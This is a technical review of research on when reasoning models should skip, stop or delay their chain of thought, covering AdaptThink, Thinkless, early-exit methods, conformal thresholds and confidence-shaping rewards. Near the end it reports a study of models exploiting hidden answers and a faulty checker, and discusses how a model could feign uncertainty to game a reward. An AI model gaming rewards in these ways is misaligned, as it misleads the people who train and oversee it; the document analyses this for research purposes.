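Skipping a chain of thought can save thousands of tokens, while skipping a layer saves only part of the work for one token. Reasoning models usually write their chain of thought between two markers and then write a solution for the user. A developer can make a model skip the reasoning by closing the thinking section before the model has written anything in it, though the solution may still include some working. In this mode, a version of R1 with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 280 tokens per problem on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and 658 on MATH-500.

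Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptThink*, first checked when answering without thinking is good enough. They had a seven-billion-parameter version of R1 answer each MATH-500 problem 16 times with thinking and 16 times without. On the three easiest of the five difficulty levels, accuracy was about the same either way, and on the easiest level it was slightly higher without thinking.

They then trained models to choose. The goal was to skip thinking as often as possible without becoming less accurate:

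maximise E[S] subject to E[R] ≥ E[R₀].

S is 1 if the response skips thinking and 0 if it doesn't, R is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it's wrong, and R₀ is the same for the model before this training. To make the problem trainable, they replaced the condition with a penalty of weight λ, which gives E[S + λ(R − R₀)]. Dividing by λ and writing δ for 1/λ gives a score for each response to a question x:

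A = δS + R − R̄₀(x),

where R̄₀(x) is how often the original model got that question right. Training minimises

−E[min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)].

Here ρ is the response's probability under the model being trained, divided by its probability under the procedure that generated it. The formula makes responses with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely, and clipping limits how much one update can change these probabilities. The original model never skips thinking, so its own responses would include no examples of skipping that works. The training procedure therefore forces half of the responses to skip thinking and half to start with it.

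Dong, Qin and Shah later tested a version with δ = 0.05 in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026). Suppose the original model gets a question right 90% of the time. If accuracy is still 90% with thinking and 87% without it, thinking scores 0 on average and skipping scores 0.05 + 0.87 − 0.90 = 0.02, so the model learns to skip. If accuracy without thinking is only 80%, skipping scores −0.05 and the model learns to think.

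So δ is the accuracy the developer will give up on each question to avoid thinking, and training no longer enforces the original condition. If skipping lowered accuracy by four points on every question, training would still favour skipping every time, and overall accuracy would fall by four points. On a question that the model solves 4% of the time with thinking and never without, it would learn to skip thinking and so never solve it.

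In the event, the 1.5-billion-parameter model became slightly more accurate on three sets of maths problems.

| Test | Accuracy, always thinking | Accuracy, never thinking | Accuracy, AdaptThink | Tokens saved by AdaptThink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.0% | 69.8% | 83.1% | 50.9% |
| MATH-500 | 80.6% | 67.2% | 82.0% | 63.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 29.4% | 14.0% | 31.0% | 44.7% |

AdaptThink's training used about 40,000 maths problems, so some of the improvement may come from the extra maths training rather than from skipping reasoning. The benefit is also smaller on other subjects. Dong and colleagues found that a seven-billion-parameter AdaptThink model used 36% fewer tokens than the original model on GSM8K and 56% fewer on MATH-500, with slightly higher accuracy on both. On MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, it used only 20% fewer. Accuracy fell by one point, but this small change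 hides larger ones. On 9.5% of the questions, the original model was right and AdaptThink was wrong, so AdaptThink must have corrected the original's answers on about 8.5%. Some of these changes are due to chance, because both models sample their answers at random.

Fang, Ma and Wang (2025), in *Thinkless*, use a different reward. The model's first token selects a short or a long response. A right short answer earns 1, a right long answer earns 1 − γ, and any wrong answer earns −1. If the model is right with probability p after a short response and q after a long one, the average rewards are 2p − 1 and (2 − γ)q − 1, so the short response wins when

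p > q(1 − γ/2).

With γ at 0.1, a model that is right 90% of the time after long reasoning should answer briefly if its brief answers are right more than 85.5% of the time. If long reasoning succeeds only 4% of the time, the threshold is 3.8%. Unlike AdaptThink's fixed allowance, this rule gives the model no incentive to abandon a hard problem that only long reasoning can solve.

Ordinary reinforcement learning spreads its updates over every token of a response, so the token that chooses the length gets very little weight. In early tests, this led the model to use one length for nearly everything. Fang and colleagues fixed the problem by giving that token its own weight, which doesn't depend on the length of the response.

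| Test | Accuracy, original model | Accuracy, Thinkless | Tokens saved | Long responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 83.5% | 84.2% | 67% | 13% |
| Minerva Algebra | 95.8% | 94.6% | 62% | 26% |
| MATH-500 | 86.1% | 81.8% | 55% | 52% |
| AIME 2024 | 28.0% | 27.3% | 61% | 100% |

On AIME the model chose long reasoning every time, so the saving there must have come from shorter chains of thought. On MATH-500, deciding at random when to use long reasoning, at about the same rate, gave 76.1%, almost six points less than Thinkless, which suggests that the model's choices were informative. But the saving on MATH-500 came with a score more than four points below the original model's.

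Later methods make this choice in different ways. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes AutoThink, which inserts an ellipsis that makes the model think on some attempts but not others. AutoThink then uses several stages of reinforcement learning to teach the model when to think. Dong and colleagues mention a medical model that can answer directly, reason briefly or reason at length.

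Much of what reinforcement learning teaches a model may be when to use its skills. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) took models before their reasoning training and steered them towards behaviours such as checking a result, at moments chosen by the trained version. This closed about 76% of the performance gap between the two versions when the trained one had learned by reinforcement, but only 11% when it had learned by imitating another model's reasoning. The result concerns steps within a chain of thought, so it only indirectly supports training models to choose whether to start one.

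### Which part of a system should reason

When several copies of a model work together, the choice of whether to reason first can differ for each copy. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one model, the orchestrator, plans the work and hands tasks to others that search the web, run code or read files. In the main comparison, all of them were Qwen3 models with eight billion parameters. GAIA tests general use of tools, and GPQA covers science.

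| Who reasons | GAIA | GPQA | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 12.7% | 42.4% | 20.0% |
| Helpers only | 15.8% | 41.9% | 25.0% |
| Orchestrator only | 23.0% | 58.6% | 55.0% |
| Everyone | 24.8% | 58.6% | 55.0% |

Letting the orchestrator reason added only 0.6 seconds per question, because better planning cut the average number of tool calls from 2.7 to 1.1. Letting the helpers reason added 6.1 seconds, because each call then included its own chain of thought. A helper with a narrow task can often answer without reasoning first if the orchestrator has already reasoned about the task.

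### Effort settings and routers

Developers have mostly let users decide how much a model reasons. Fang and colleagues describe two common controls, a fixed limit on reasoning tokens and an instruction that turns reasoning on or off. Qwen3 accepts a token limit, and GPT-5 has graded levels of effort. To choose the right setting, users have to know how hard a question is before anyone has tried it. For example, GPT-5 at its minimum setting got most of the long additions described earlier right but few of the multiplications, which a user might not have expected.

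A router automatically sends each question to a suitable model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used one to choose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. In the Thinkless experiments, a router that relied on a separate seven-billion-parameter model scored 85.9% on GSM8K, slightly better than Thinkless itself, while using long reasoning on only 2% of the problems. On MATH-500 it scored 79.5%, about two points worse than Thinkless. Routers and learned switches both choose before any reasoning has taken place, so a question that looks easy but contains a trap will not get long reasoning.

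### Putting the answer before the explanation

Skipping the thinking section is a milder step than making a model answer first and explain afterwards. An explanation that comes after the answer can't have helped to produce it. Jason Wei and colleagues tested answering first in 2022, in the paper that popularised chain-of-thought prompting. On school maths problems, models that gave the answer before the reasoning did about as well as models that gave no reasoning.

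In what amounts to a newer test, Dong and colleagues let each model finish thinking, then compared the solution it wrote on its own with the answer it gave when made to write "Final answer:" immediately. Two small versions of R1 thought for fewer than 200 tokens on average about GSM8K problems and normally worked the problems out in their written solutions. Answering immediately lowered accuracy from 89.2% to 83.2% for one and from 79.0% to 66.0% for the other. For the Qwen3 models, which had already reasoned at length, it changed accuracy by at most two points on GSM8K, MATH-500 and MMLU-Pro.

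A developer can safely put the answer first if the model has already reasoned out of sight. Without that reasoning, the model has to state its initial guess. Letting it correct itself in the explanation reduces the harm, but only if the reader, or the program that extracts the answer, reads past the first line.

### Signals for stopping partway

Stopping partway lets the decision depend on how the reasoning is going. In an example from Dong and colleagues, Darrell and Allen's ages are in the ratio 7 to 11 and add up to 162, and the question is how old Allen will be in ten years. The right answer is 109. Qwen3-32B reasoned for 1,060 tokens, and forcing it to answer at seven points gave the following results.

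| Reasoning tokens so far | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

The first answer, 99, is Allen's age now. A rule that stopped when two answers in a row agreed would stop at 128 tokens and get the question wrong. Requiring three matching answers in a row would give the right answer, but only at 1,024 tokens, when the model had almost finished.

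One such method, Dynasor, asks the model for an answer at regular intervals and stops the reasoning after three in a row agree, according to *When Is Thinking Enough?* (Xiang, Ji and colleagues, 2026). DEER relies on confidence instead. When the model writes a word such as "Wait", DEER has it produce a trial answer, and ends the reasoning if the model gives that answer a high enough probability. In the version Xiang and colleagues tested, the model must also close its thinking section itself after the trial answer. When they removed this requirement and used confidence alone, accuracy on MATH-500 was lower than with either the full method or the closing requirement alone. They attribute this to overconfidence in wrong answers.

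The paper's own method, DTSR, asks the model to judge whether its reasoning is sufficient. When a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively" appears, and at least 64 tokens have passed since the last check, DTSR shows the model the question and the reasoning so far in a fresh prompt and asks for a score from 0 to 100. DTSR stops the reasoning only if the score is 100. These are the average accuracies and token counts over four sets of maths problems and one set of science questions.

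| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 81.9%, 6,510 | 84.4%, 5,761 | 84.7%, 5,638 |
| No thinking | 70.5%, 1,458 | 73.6%, 1,302 | 71.6%, 1,123 |
| DEER | 79.3%, 4,532 | 83.0%, 4,367 | 83.1%, 4,318 |
| DTSR | 81.0%, 4,428 | 84.8%, 3,748 | 84.6%, 4,010 |

DTSR beat DEER on both measures for all three models, though by small margins. One of the five tests has only 40 problems, so a single problem moves its score by 2.5 points. Asking for the score in a fresh prompt seems to help. When the researchers asked for it in the middle of the chain of thought instead, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 95.0% to 94.2% and the responses grew from 2,247 tokens to 3,254. This is similar to the finding that models are more confident in answers labelled as their own, although the model wasn't told whose reasoning it was judging in either case.

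Asking the model for a judgement also works when a task has no short answer to compare. On programming problems, DTSR cut responses by more than half with little loss of accuracy. DEER and Dynasor can't easily be used for an essay or a long program, because they would have to keep producing complete drafts.

A probe can read the model's activations without an extra prompt. *Thought Calibration*, as summarised in *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026), trains probes to predict whether the current answer will match the final one. Results for probes vary widely. Wang and colleagues trained one on AIME problems for Qwen3-8B, and it was consistently the most efficient signal they tried on that model. Dong and colleagues trained a simple probe on the same model to predict whether stopping was safe, and its AUC was only 0.69 on MATH-500 and 0.73 on MMLU-Pro, where 0.5 is chance.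 It saved 14.1% of tokens on MATH-500, compared with 25.2% for a rule based on forced answers. The two teams used different training data and targets, so the gap may be due more to the probes' design than to what the activations contain.

### Choosing a threshold from an error limit

All these methods need a threshold, but the one that keeps errors below a given limit, such as 5%, may differ between signals, models and sets of questions. *Conformal Thinking* lets the developer choose the error limit and calculates the threshold from it.

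The developer first collects questions with known answers and records the model's signal and its forced answer at each step. For every candidate threshold, the method calculates how often the model would have stopped and been wrong. It then adds a margin, because a threshold can look safe on a small sample by luck. Among the thresholds that still meet the limit, it picks the one that wastes the fewest steps after the first right answer. It can compare different signals in the same way, including the plain number of tokens. The result is a guarantee of the form

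P(true error rate ≤ limit) ≥ 1 − δ.

In Dong and colleagues' version of the test, a developer needs at least 59 questions to be 95% confident that a rule meets a 5% limit, even if the rule loses none of them. This is because a rule that loses 5% of questions on average has a 0.95⁵⁹ chance, or about 4.9%, of losing none out of 59.

The error rate here is the share of all questions on which the model stops confidently and is wrong. If it stops early on only a tenth of questions, a 5% limit allows half of those early answers to be wrong. As with calibration, the rule may also do badly on one type of question even if the average is within the limit.

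Wang and colleagues added a rule for giving up because confidence thresholds don't help with hopeless problems. A model that can't solve a problem may never become confident, so it reasons until it runs out of tokens. Their lower threshold requires confidence to rise on a schedule:

minimum confidence = l + (u − l) / (1 + e^(−c(w − sB))).

Here w is the number of tokens so far and B is the full budget. The minimum confidence rises from l to u. The rise is centred at a fraction s of the budget, and c sets how steep it is. With a budget of 10,000 tokens, l = 0, u = 0.9, s = 0.5 and c = 0.001, the model needs a confidence of 0.04 to continue after 2,000 tokens, 0.45 after 5,000 and 0.86 after 8,000. If its confidence is 0.40 at the halfway point, it stops.

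The method also limits the loss from giving up, which is the share of the remaining steps at which the model would have had the right answer. If ten steps remained and the model would have been right at the last four, the loss is 0.4.

The team tested the rule on mixes of problems that Qwen3-8B could and couldn't solve. When three-quarters were solvable, the confidence threshold accounted for most of the saving. When half or more were unsolvable, that threshold saved little by itself because many attempts ran to the limit. In those mixes, adding the lower threshold gave similar accuracy with fewer tokens.

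The guarantee depends on assumptions that the developer can't fully check. Wang and colleagues assume that errors change steadily with the threshold and that giving up doesn't interfere with the limit on confident errors. The new questions also have to resemble the sample. When the sample had shorter chains of thought than the test questions, the give-up rule had trouble staying within its limit, probably because its schedule is measured in tokens.

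### Models that go on reasoning

A model may keep reasoning even when a method picks a good place to stop. DEER and many similar methods end the reasoning by inserting the marker that closes the thinking section. *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning* (Koh, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that some models then continued reasoning in what should have been the final answer, and later wrote a second closing marker themselves.

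The table shows how often this happened and how it affected the savings, averaged over five tests. The savings are calculated from the token counts that Koh and colleagues report.

| Model and method | Second marker | Accuracy change (points) | Thinking tokens saved | All tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B, DEER | 2.2% | −9.2 | 26% | 19% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B, Dynasor | 2.5% | −8.5 | 48% | 36% |
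| Qwen3-14B, DEER | 1.3% | −0.6 | 32% | 26% |
| Qwen3-14B, Dynasor | 2.8% | −10.2 | 64% | 40% |
| R1-Distill-14B, DEER | 16.3% | −3.6 | 22% | 4% |
| R1-Distill-14B, Dynasor | 28.4% | −2.9 | 45% | 14% |
| QwQ-32B, DEER | 33.9% | +0.1 | 44% | 9% |
| QwQ-32B, Dynasor | 22.8% | +1.1 | 57% | 25% |

DEER saved 9% of QwQ-32B's tokens, though counting only the thinking section would put the saving at 44%. In some other results, stopping early lowered accuracy. Dynasor, for example, saved 40% of Qwen3-14B's tokens but lowered its accuracy by ten points, so it often stopped the model too soon.

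The extra text looks like unfinished reasoning. It contained most of the "Wait"s, and it tended to be longer when the method had cut more of the chain of thought (a correlation of 0.67). For R1-Distill-14B with DEER on MATH-500, the second marker never appeared when the model had closed its thinking section by itself, but it appeared about 40% of the time when DEER had removed at least 90% of the reasoning.

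Koh and colleagues suspected that the inserted marker had too little attention weight in the calculation of later tokens. Increasing that weight in R1-Distill-14B reduced the rate from 16.3% to 3.8% with DEER and shortened the answers by almost half. Average accuracy rose from 73.3% to 75.1%. But on the questions where the model had been using the answer section to finish reasoning that DEER had interrupted, accuracy fell from 92% to 80% on MATH-500 and from 84% to 68% on GSM8K.

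A simpler remedy, adding a phrase before the marker to announce the move to the answer, worked about as well. It reduced the rate to 0.1%, with an accuracy of 74.6%. Forbidding a second marker led to longer answers and lowered accuracy to 69.4%, because the model went on reasoning without ever closing the section.

### A learned rule or a fixed budget

Researchers usually compare early exit with letting the model finish. In June 2026, Dong and colleagues compared it with a tougher baseline, a fixed budget that cuts off reasoning on every question after the same number of tokens. They tested both methods on 15 combinations of model and question set. Each method could lose at most 5% of questions, meaning questions the model gets right with full reasoning but wrong when stopped early.

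The learned rule makes the model answer at up to 14 points in its reasoning and uses a small classifier to decide whether to stop. The classifier's inputs are the number of tokens used, the model's confidence, how long the answer has stayed the same and how often the reasoning contains words such as "wait". On average, the learned rule saved 22.7% of tokens, compared with 20.5% for the fixed budget, but the results varied widely.

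| Model and test | Fixed budget | Stable answers only | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, GSM8K | 33.6% | 23.8% | 50.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 13.7% | 9.6% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, GPQA-Diamond | 4.7% | 8.8% | 19.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, MMLU-Pro | 33.4% | 26.8% | 19.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, MMLU-Pro | 30.2% | 18.8% | 23.9% |

Waiting for stable answers saved less than the fixed budget in 14 of the 15 combinations. A policy that could choose among four single signals, including confidence, saved less in 13. These were simplified versions of the published methods, so the test doesn't rank DEER or Dynasor themselves. But it does show how confident wrong answers reduce the savings. If a signal is sometimes high when the answer is wrong, only a very strict threshold will meet the 5% limit, and a threshold that strict rarely stops reasoning early.

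The fixed budget does well on MMLU-Pro because the models get 18% to 41% of its questions wrong even with full reasoning. Cutting off long attempts at those questions saves tokens and can't lose a right answer. *Conformal Thinking* saves tokens in the same way by giving up, though a service that cuts off a hopeless attempt and presents the result as an answer hasn't helped the user. The budget does badly on GPQA-Diamond because a few right answers arrive very late. For one in ten of the GPQA-Diamond questions that the Qwen3 models get right, the answer settles only after about 6,000 to 7,500 tokens. A single budget has to be large enough for those questions, while the learned rule can stop sooner on the rest.

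The better choice also depends on the error limit. In eight of the 15 combinations, the better choice changed at least once as the limit rose from 5% to 20%. Prices matter too, because some services charge for sending the reasoning back to the model for each trial answer. On the maths problems where the learned rule did best, it lost its advantage once each re-sent token cost more than about 3% to 8% of the price of a newly written one.

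Generating fewer tokens doesn't always produce a faster answer. In tests by Xiang and colleagues, DEER took 4.2 seconds per MATH-500 problem, compared with 3.1 for full reasoning, because their setup made all the problems wait for one another before each check. Dong and colleagues used software that could branch off for a trial answer and then resume, and response times fell in line with the number of tokens. The fixed budget was especially good at preventing long waits. On MMLU-Pro, the slowest tenth of responses took at least 48 seconds with the budget, 63 with the learned rule and 139 with full reasoning.

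Both approaches often failed when the questions changed. Dong and colleagues set up each method on one test and used it on another, and each exceeded the 5% limit in 18 of 44 cases. Most failures occurred when the new questions needed longer reasoning. For Qwen3-8B, moving from GSM8K to MATH-500 lost 22.6% of questions with the fixed budget and 21.6% with the learned rule, even though the learned rule responds to each question individually. Choosing new thresholds on a sample of the new questions brought the average loss back within the limit every time. But operators of a live service can't detect the problem from the stopped runs alone, because those runs don't show the answers the model would have reached. They have to let some questions run to the end and check them.

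### When more reasoning spoils a right answer

Stopping early can also prevent a model from reasoning its way out of a correct answer. *Learning to Reason With Adaptive Computation* (2016), which builds on Graves's method, includes an early example about a bird standing on a line. The network gave the wrong answer after several steps but would have been right if it had stopped after one.

Modern examples are harder to interpret. With DTSR, Qwen3-14B's score on OlympiadBench rose from 67.0% to 68.9%, although it wrote a third fewer tokens. Some full-length attempts may have failed only because they reached the 16,000-token limit. On MATH-500, DTSR scored higher than full reasoning at every smaller limit tested, but lost its advantage at 16,000. In those cases, the extra reasoning may have used up the tokens needed for an answer without changing the model's conclusion.

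Dong and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how often early exit rescues an answer, because

fall in accuracy = share of questions lost − share rescued.

On GSM8K and MATH-500 with the Qwen3 models, the learned rule lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 2.9 points. It lost the right answer on an average of at most 3.6% of questions, so it can have rescued the right answer on no more than about 1.2%. Stopping early therefore lost at least twice as many right answers as it saved on these problems, although overthinking does ruin some.

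## Training that penalises early confidence

Early exit cuts the text that a model writes after settling on an answer. Developers can also train the model to settle later, so that more of its reasoning can affect the answer. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built a reward for this in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*. The reward targets premature confidence, a pattern in which a model forced to answer near the start of its chain of thought already gives its final answer.

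### Early confidence and flawed reasoning

The team first checked whether early confidence goes with bad reasoning. They used two 32-billion-parameter models and four sets of multiple-choice questions: CSQA (common sense), GPQA (science), LSAT (logic puzzles from the US law school admission test) and MuSR. They cut each chain of thought at eleven checkpoints, from 0% to 100% of its length, and made the model answer several times at each. They used the share of answers that matched the final answer as the measure of the model's confidence at that point. They calculated the rank correlation between confidence and position in the text, which is 1 if confidence rises at every checkpoint and about 0 if it has no trend. Responses with a correlation below 0.4 counted as prematurely confident.

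This measure captures how steadily confidence rises, but not how high it starts. If confidence climbs one point at a time from 90% to 100%, the correlation is 1, so the response counts as gradual. If confidence fluctuates between 20% and 40% and jumps to 100% only at the last checkpoint, the correlation is typically about 0.25, so the response counts as premature even though the model committed late.

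OpenAI's o3-mini checked each chain of thought for flaws by splitting it into single statements and comparing each one with the question and earlier statements. It flagged misreadings, ignored evidence, unsupported claims, contradictions, and final answers that did not follow from the reasoning. In one example, the question was what committing murder could prevent someone from doing. The model wrote that murder leads to jail rather than preventing it, then answered "go to jail".

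| Test | Flaws per response, premature | Flaws per response, gradual | Any flaw, premature | Any flaw, gradual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA | 0.47 | 0.17 | 40.0% | 16.2% |
| GPQA | 2.78 | 2.50 | 91.5% | 81.9% |
| LSAT | 5.84 | 4.36 | about 94% | about 94% |
| MuSR | 1.14 | 1.05 | 66.1% | 63.3% |

Prematurely confident responses had 2.8 times as many flaws on CSQA and 1.3 times as many on LSAT, but only 1.1 times as many on GPQA and MuSR. On MuSR, they had fewer flaws at some thresholds other than 0.4.

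Wrong answers usually come with flawed reasoning, which alone could link it to premature confidence. Among right answers only, 10.0% of the premature group's responses on CSQA had flawed reasoning, against 4.8% in the comparison group. On GPQA the shares were 71.4% and 56.8%. The link remains, but on CSQA the gap shrinks from 24 percentage points to five. Judging by the published percentages, the premature group on CSQA had only about 30 responses, about 20 of them right, so the 10.0% may represent two responses.

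The auditor also makes mistakes. When DeepSeek's R1 replaced o3-mini as the auditor, the two agreed 84% of the time on whether a CSQA response had any flaw, and the gap narrowed to 30.0% against 20.4%. One of the paper's main examples is doubtful. The question is which ideas a man who thinks of criminal justice as a computer program might not like. The model wrote that he would probably favour "control model" and answered "manual". Gai and colleagues call this a contradiction, but it makes sense to reject an option he would favour when the question is about what he would dislike.

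Better evidence comes from Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), who gave small models a way to cheat. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, they trained the models either on maths questions whose index number was secretly the answer, or with a faulty checker that accepted any multiple of five. The models learned both tricks, and their confidence rose earlier when they used them. For one three-billion-parameter model, the agreement among repeated forced answers separated cheating from honest reasoning with an AUC of 0.92 for the hidden answers and 0.94 for the faulty checker. The probability of the right answer gave an AUC of 0.95 for the hidden answers but only 0.10 for the faulty checker, far worse than guessing. Exploiting the faulty checker led to wrong answers, so the model could be sure of its answer from the start while the right answer stayed improbable.

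### Changing what the model learns from

DeepSeek trained R1 with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each attempt at a question against the other attempts in its group. This score is called the advantage, A, and training maximises the average over all tokens of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A) − βD.

The ratio ρ and the clipping work as they do in AdaptThink, but on single tokens, and βD penalises drift from the original model. Every token in an attempt shares the same A. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that text written after the right answer has emerged can therefore be reinforced as much as the text that led to it.

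Gai and colleagues kept GRPO and changed only the advantage, a method they call progressive confidence shaping. They force answers at six checkpoints, from 0% to 100% of the chain of thought in steps of 20, and record the share that are right, c. The penalty is

P = η(0.5c₀ + 0.3c₂₀ + 0.1c₄₀ − 0.1c₆₀ − 0.3c₈₀ − 0.5c₁₀₀),

and the new advantage is A − P. The number η sets the strength of the penalty. In the table, η is 1.

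| What happens during the reasoning | Share right at the six checkpoints | P | Change in advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly sure from the start | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 1, 1 | −0.08 | +0.08 |
| Works the answer out | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 1 | −0.77 | +0.77 |
| Knows the answer throughout | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Never finds the answer | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Has the answer and loses it | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | +0.9 | −0.9 |

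The second response gains much more than the first, which is the purpose of the method. But because the weights add up to zero, a model that knows the answer throughout gets no penalty and only misses the bonus it would have earned by working the answer out. A correct answer about the capital of France therefore earns less reward than a correct answer to 17 × 24, even when instant recall is the best way to answer.

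The table also shows a gap in the method. Forced answers count only if they are right, so a model that is sure of a wrong answer from start to finish gets zero, just like one that is lost throughout. The shaping does not directly discourage this most harmful kind of early commitment, although the ordinary reward still favours right answers. In the diagnosis, the team had compared forced answers with the model's own final answer. They switched to comparing them with the correct answer because the training software could already do this and because it let them reward partial progress.

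### What the training achieved

If early commitment is a defect, a model that learns to delay committing to an answer should solve problems it would otherwise get wrong. The largest effect was on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. For instance, it can reach 936 from 467, 55 and 524 with (467 + 524) − 55. The easy version used four numbers up to 10, and the hard version used four numbers up to 30.

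| Model and test | Accuracy, ordinary GRPO | Accuracy, with shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, hard Countdown | 19.1% | 61.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, easy Countdown | 79.2% | 81.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, science questions | 68.5% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, science questions | 73.9% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, science questions | 71.7% | 77.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, hard maths | 32.2% | 35.1% |

The reasoning improved as well. On hard Countdown, the share of responses with a flaw fell from 93.5% to 45.5% overall and from 23.5% to 9.2% among right answers. On the science questions, the smallest model's share fell from 71% to 59%.

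The size of the Countdown gain is uncertain, because the paper's appendix gives the ordinary model's accuracy on the hard version as about 30%, which would make the gain about 31 points instead of 42. The science results come from a multiple-choice set that the paper cites as ScienceQA, but its appendix describes a different set, SciKnowEval. The 8B model gained the most on the science questions, but with ordinary training it had scored below the 4B model, so some of its gain may come from a poor comparison run.

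The competition results are weaker still. A 1.5-billion-parameter model made 64 attempts at each of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, and the number it solved at least once rose from 11 (36.7%) to 13 (43.3%). On another competition, HMMT, the number rose from three to five, but the team had used HMMT to choose which version of the model to test.

### Credit for partial progress

The shaping gives a bigger bonus to right answers that emerge gradually, and it also rewards failed attempts that came close. For example, a failed attempt gains 0.2η if its forced answers were right half the time at the 60% and 80% checkpoints and never at the others.

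This partial credit probably matters a great deal on hard problems. After ordinary training, the model solved only 24.0% of the hard Countdown problems at least once in 128 attempts. On most of the rest, all eight attempts in a training group would fail, every advantage would be zero without the shaping, and GRPO would have no training signal. The shaping would supply one, since it can give different wrong attempts different advantages. It could hardly change which attempts are favoured when some are right, because the 0.01 setting used for hard Countdown can add at most 0.009 to an advantage, while a single right answer among eight attempts has an advantage of about 2.65.

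Gai and colleagues tested this by applying the shaping only to right answers, which removed the partial credit. Accuracy on hard Countdown still rose by 24 points over ordinary GRPO. If the two effects add up, partial credit accounts for the other 18 points. The 24-point gain is the best evidence that discouraging early confidence helps, but it doesn't quite isolate that effect, because right answers to problems that the model could not solve at once get a larger bonus, which also shifts training towards harder problems. A stricter control would give right answers a bonus of the same average size on each problem, regardless of when the confidence rose.

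### Reasoning utility and reasoning accessibility

Gai and colleagues found that training on hard problems with ordinary GRPO encourages early confidence, even though quick guesses at such problems usually fail. They explain this with two factors. Reasoning utility is how much more accurate a model is when its confidence builds gradually than when it is sure early. Reasoning accessibility is how readily the model produces gradual reasoning at the start of training.

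Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does sometimes. Suppose a model works a problem through in 1% of its attempts and guesses in the rest. If attempts are sampled in groups of eight, about 92% of the groups will contain no worked attempt, so training mostly compares guesses with other guesses and reinforces the lucky ones. The model may then learn to guess even more often. Working the problem through has high utility here, because it would succeed far more often than guessing, but its accessibility is too low for training to benefit from it.

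To estimate utility, the team trained one model with η at +1, which encourages gradual confidence, and another with η at −1, which encourages early confidence, and compared their accuracy. To estimate accessibility, they averaged the weighted sum of confidences at an early stage of training. Their four versions of Countdown gave only one pair for comparing each factor. In the pair with similar utility, the version with higher accessibility ended up with less premature confidence, as did the version with higher utility in the pair with similar accessibility.

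The evidence that hard problems cause early confidence also calls for caution, because the averaged score is close to zero both when a model is right from the start and when it never finds the answer. Ordinary GRPO scored −0.018 on hard Countdown and −0.276 on the easy version. But the model was right only 19.1% of the time on the hard version, so its score there could hardly have fallen below −0.17, while its 79.2% accuracy on the easy version allowed a score as low as −0.71. The raw scores therefore exaggerate the difference, though confidence still seems to have built less gradually on the hard problems.

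A broader experiment supports both factors. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model on 40 kinds of puzzle with ordinary rewards. They measured how much cutting the reasoning short changed the probability of the model's answer. With training, this effect shrank on 19 of them but grew on others, including Countdown, so ordinary reinforcement learning does not always make a model commit earlier. Puzzles where the reasoning mattered more before training tended to be those where it mattered more afterwards (correlation 0.40), as we would expect if accessibility matters.

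The team then took eight puzzles where reasoning had almost no effect and, before reinforcement learning, trained the model to imitate worked reasoning from o3-mini, without the final answers. The effect of the reasoning ended at about 0.4 on their scale with 64 examples, compared with 0.05 without any. Larger sets of examples also raised final accuracy from about 30% to between 50% and 63%. Making good reasoning accessible to the model therefore helped, although the examples may also have taught it how to solve the puzzles.

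Early commitment is sometimes harmless because reasoning does not always improve accuracy. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues compared a model trained to reason with one trained to answer directly. The two did about equally well on puzzles where the first model's reasoning was both uninformative and unimportant to its answer. On the other puzzles, training with reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 18 points.

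Larger models also tend to be confident earlier. Gai and colleagues found that, before they trained the models, the share of prematurely confident responses to chemistry questions rose from Qwen3-1.7B to 4B to 8B. They suggest this is why larger models gain more from shaping, but on the science questions the 4B model gained less than the 1.7B one. Larger models also know more chemistry, so some of their early confidence may be justified. The largest model tested had eight billion parameters, so it is unclear whether a much larger one would learn to reason better or just lose reward for being confident early about answers it already knows.

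### Whether a model could learn to feign uncertainty

The reward depends on forced answers, which a model can influence through what it writes. Suppose the model can answer correctly before it starts reasoning. If it states the answer and keeps to it, the shaping adds nothing. If it first writes something confusing enough to spoil the forced answers at 20% and 40%, and then recovers, its confidences are 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and its advantage rises by 0.4η, so the formula rewards unnecessary confusion.

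The drop in flaws suggests that the models did not do this on a large scale, since an auditor should notice confused reasoning. The auditor might not notice a model that stalled with vague but accurate remarks, so one would also have to check whether shaped models take longer to reach answers that they gave correctly when asked to answer at once.

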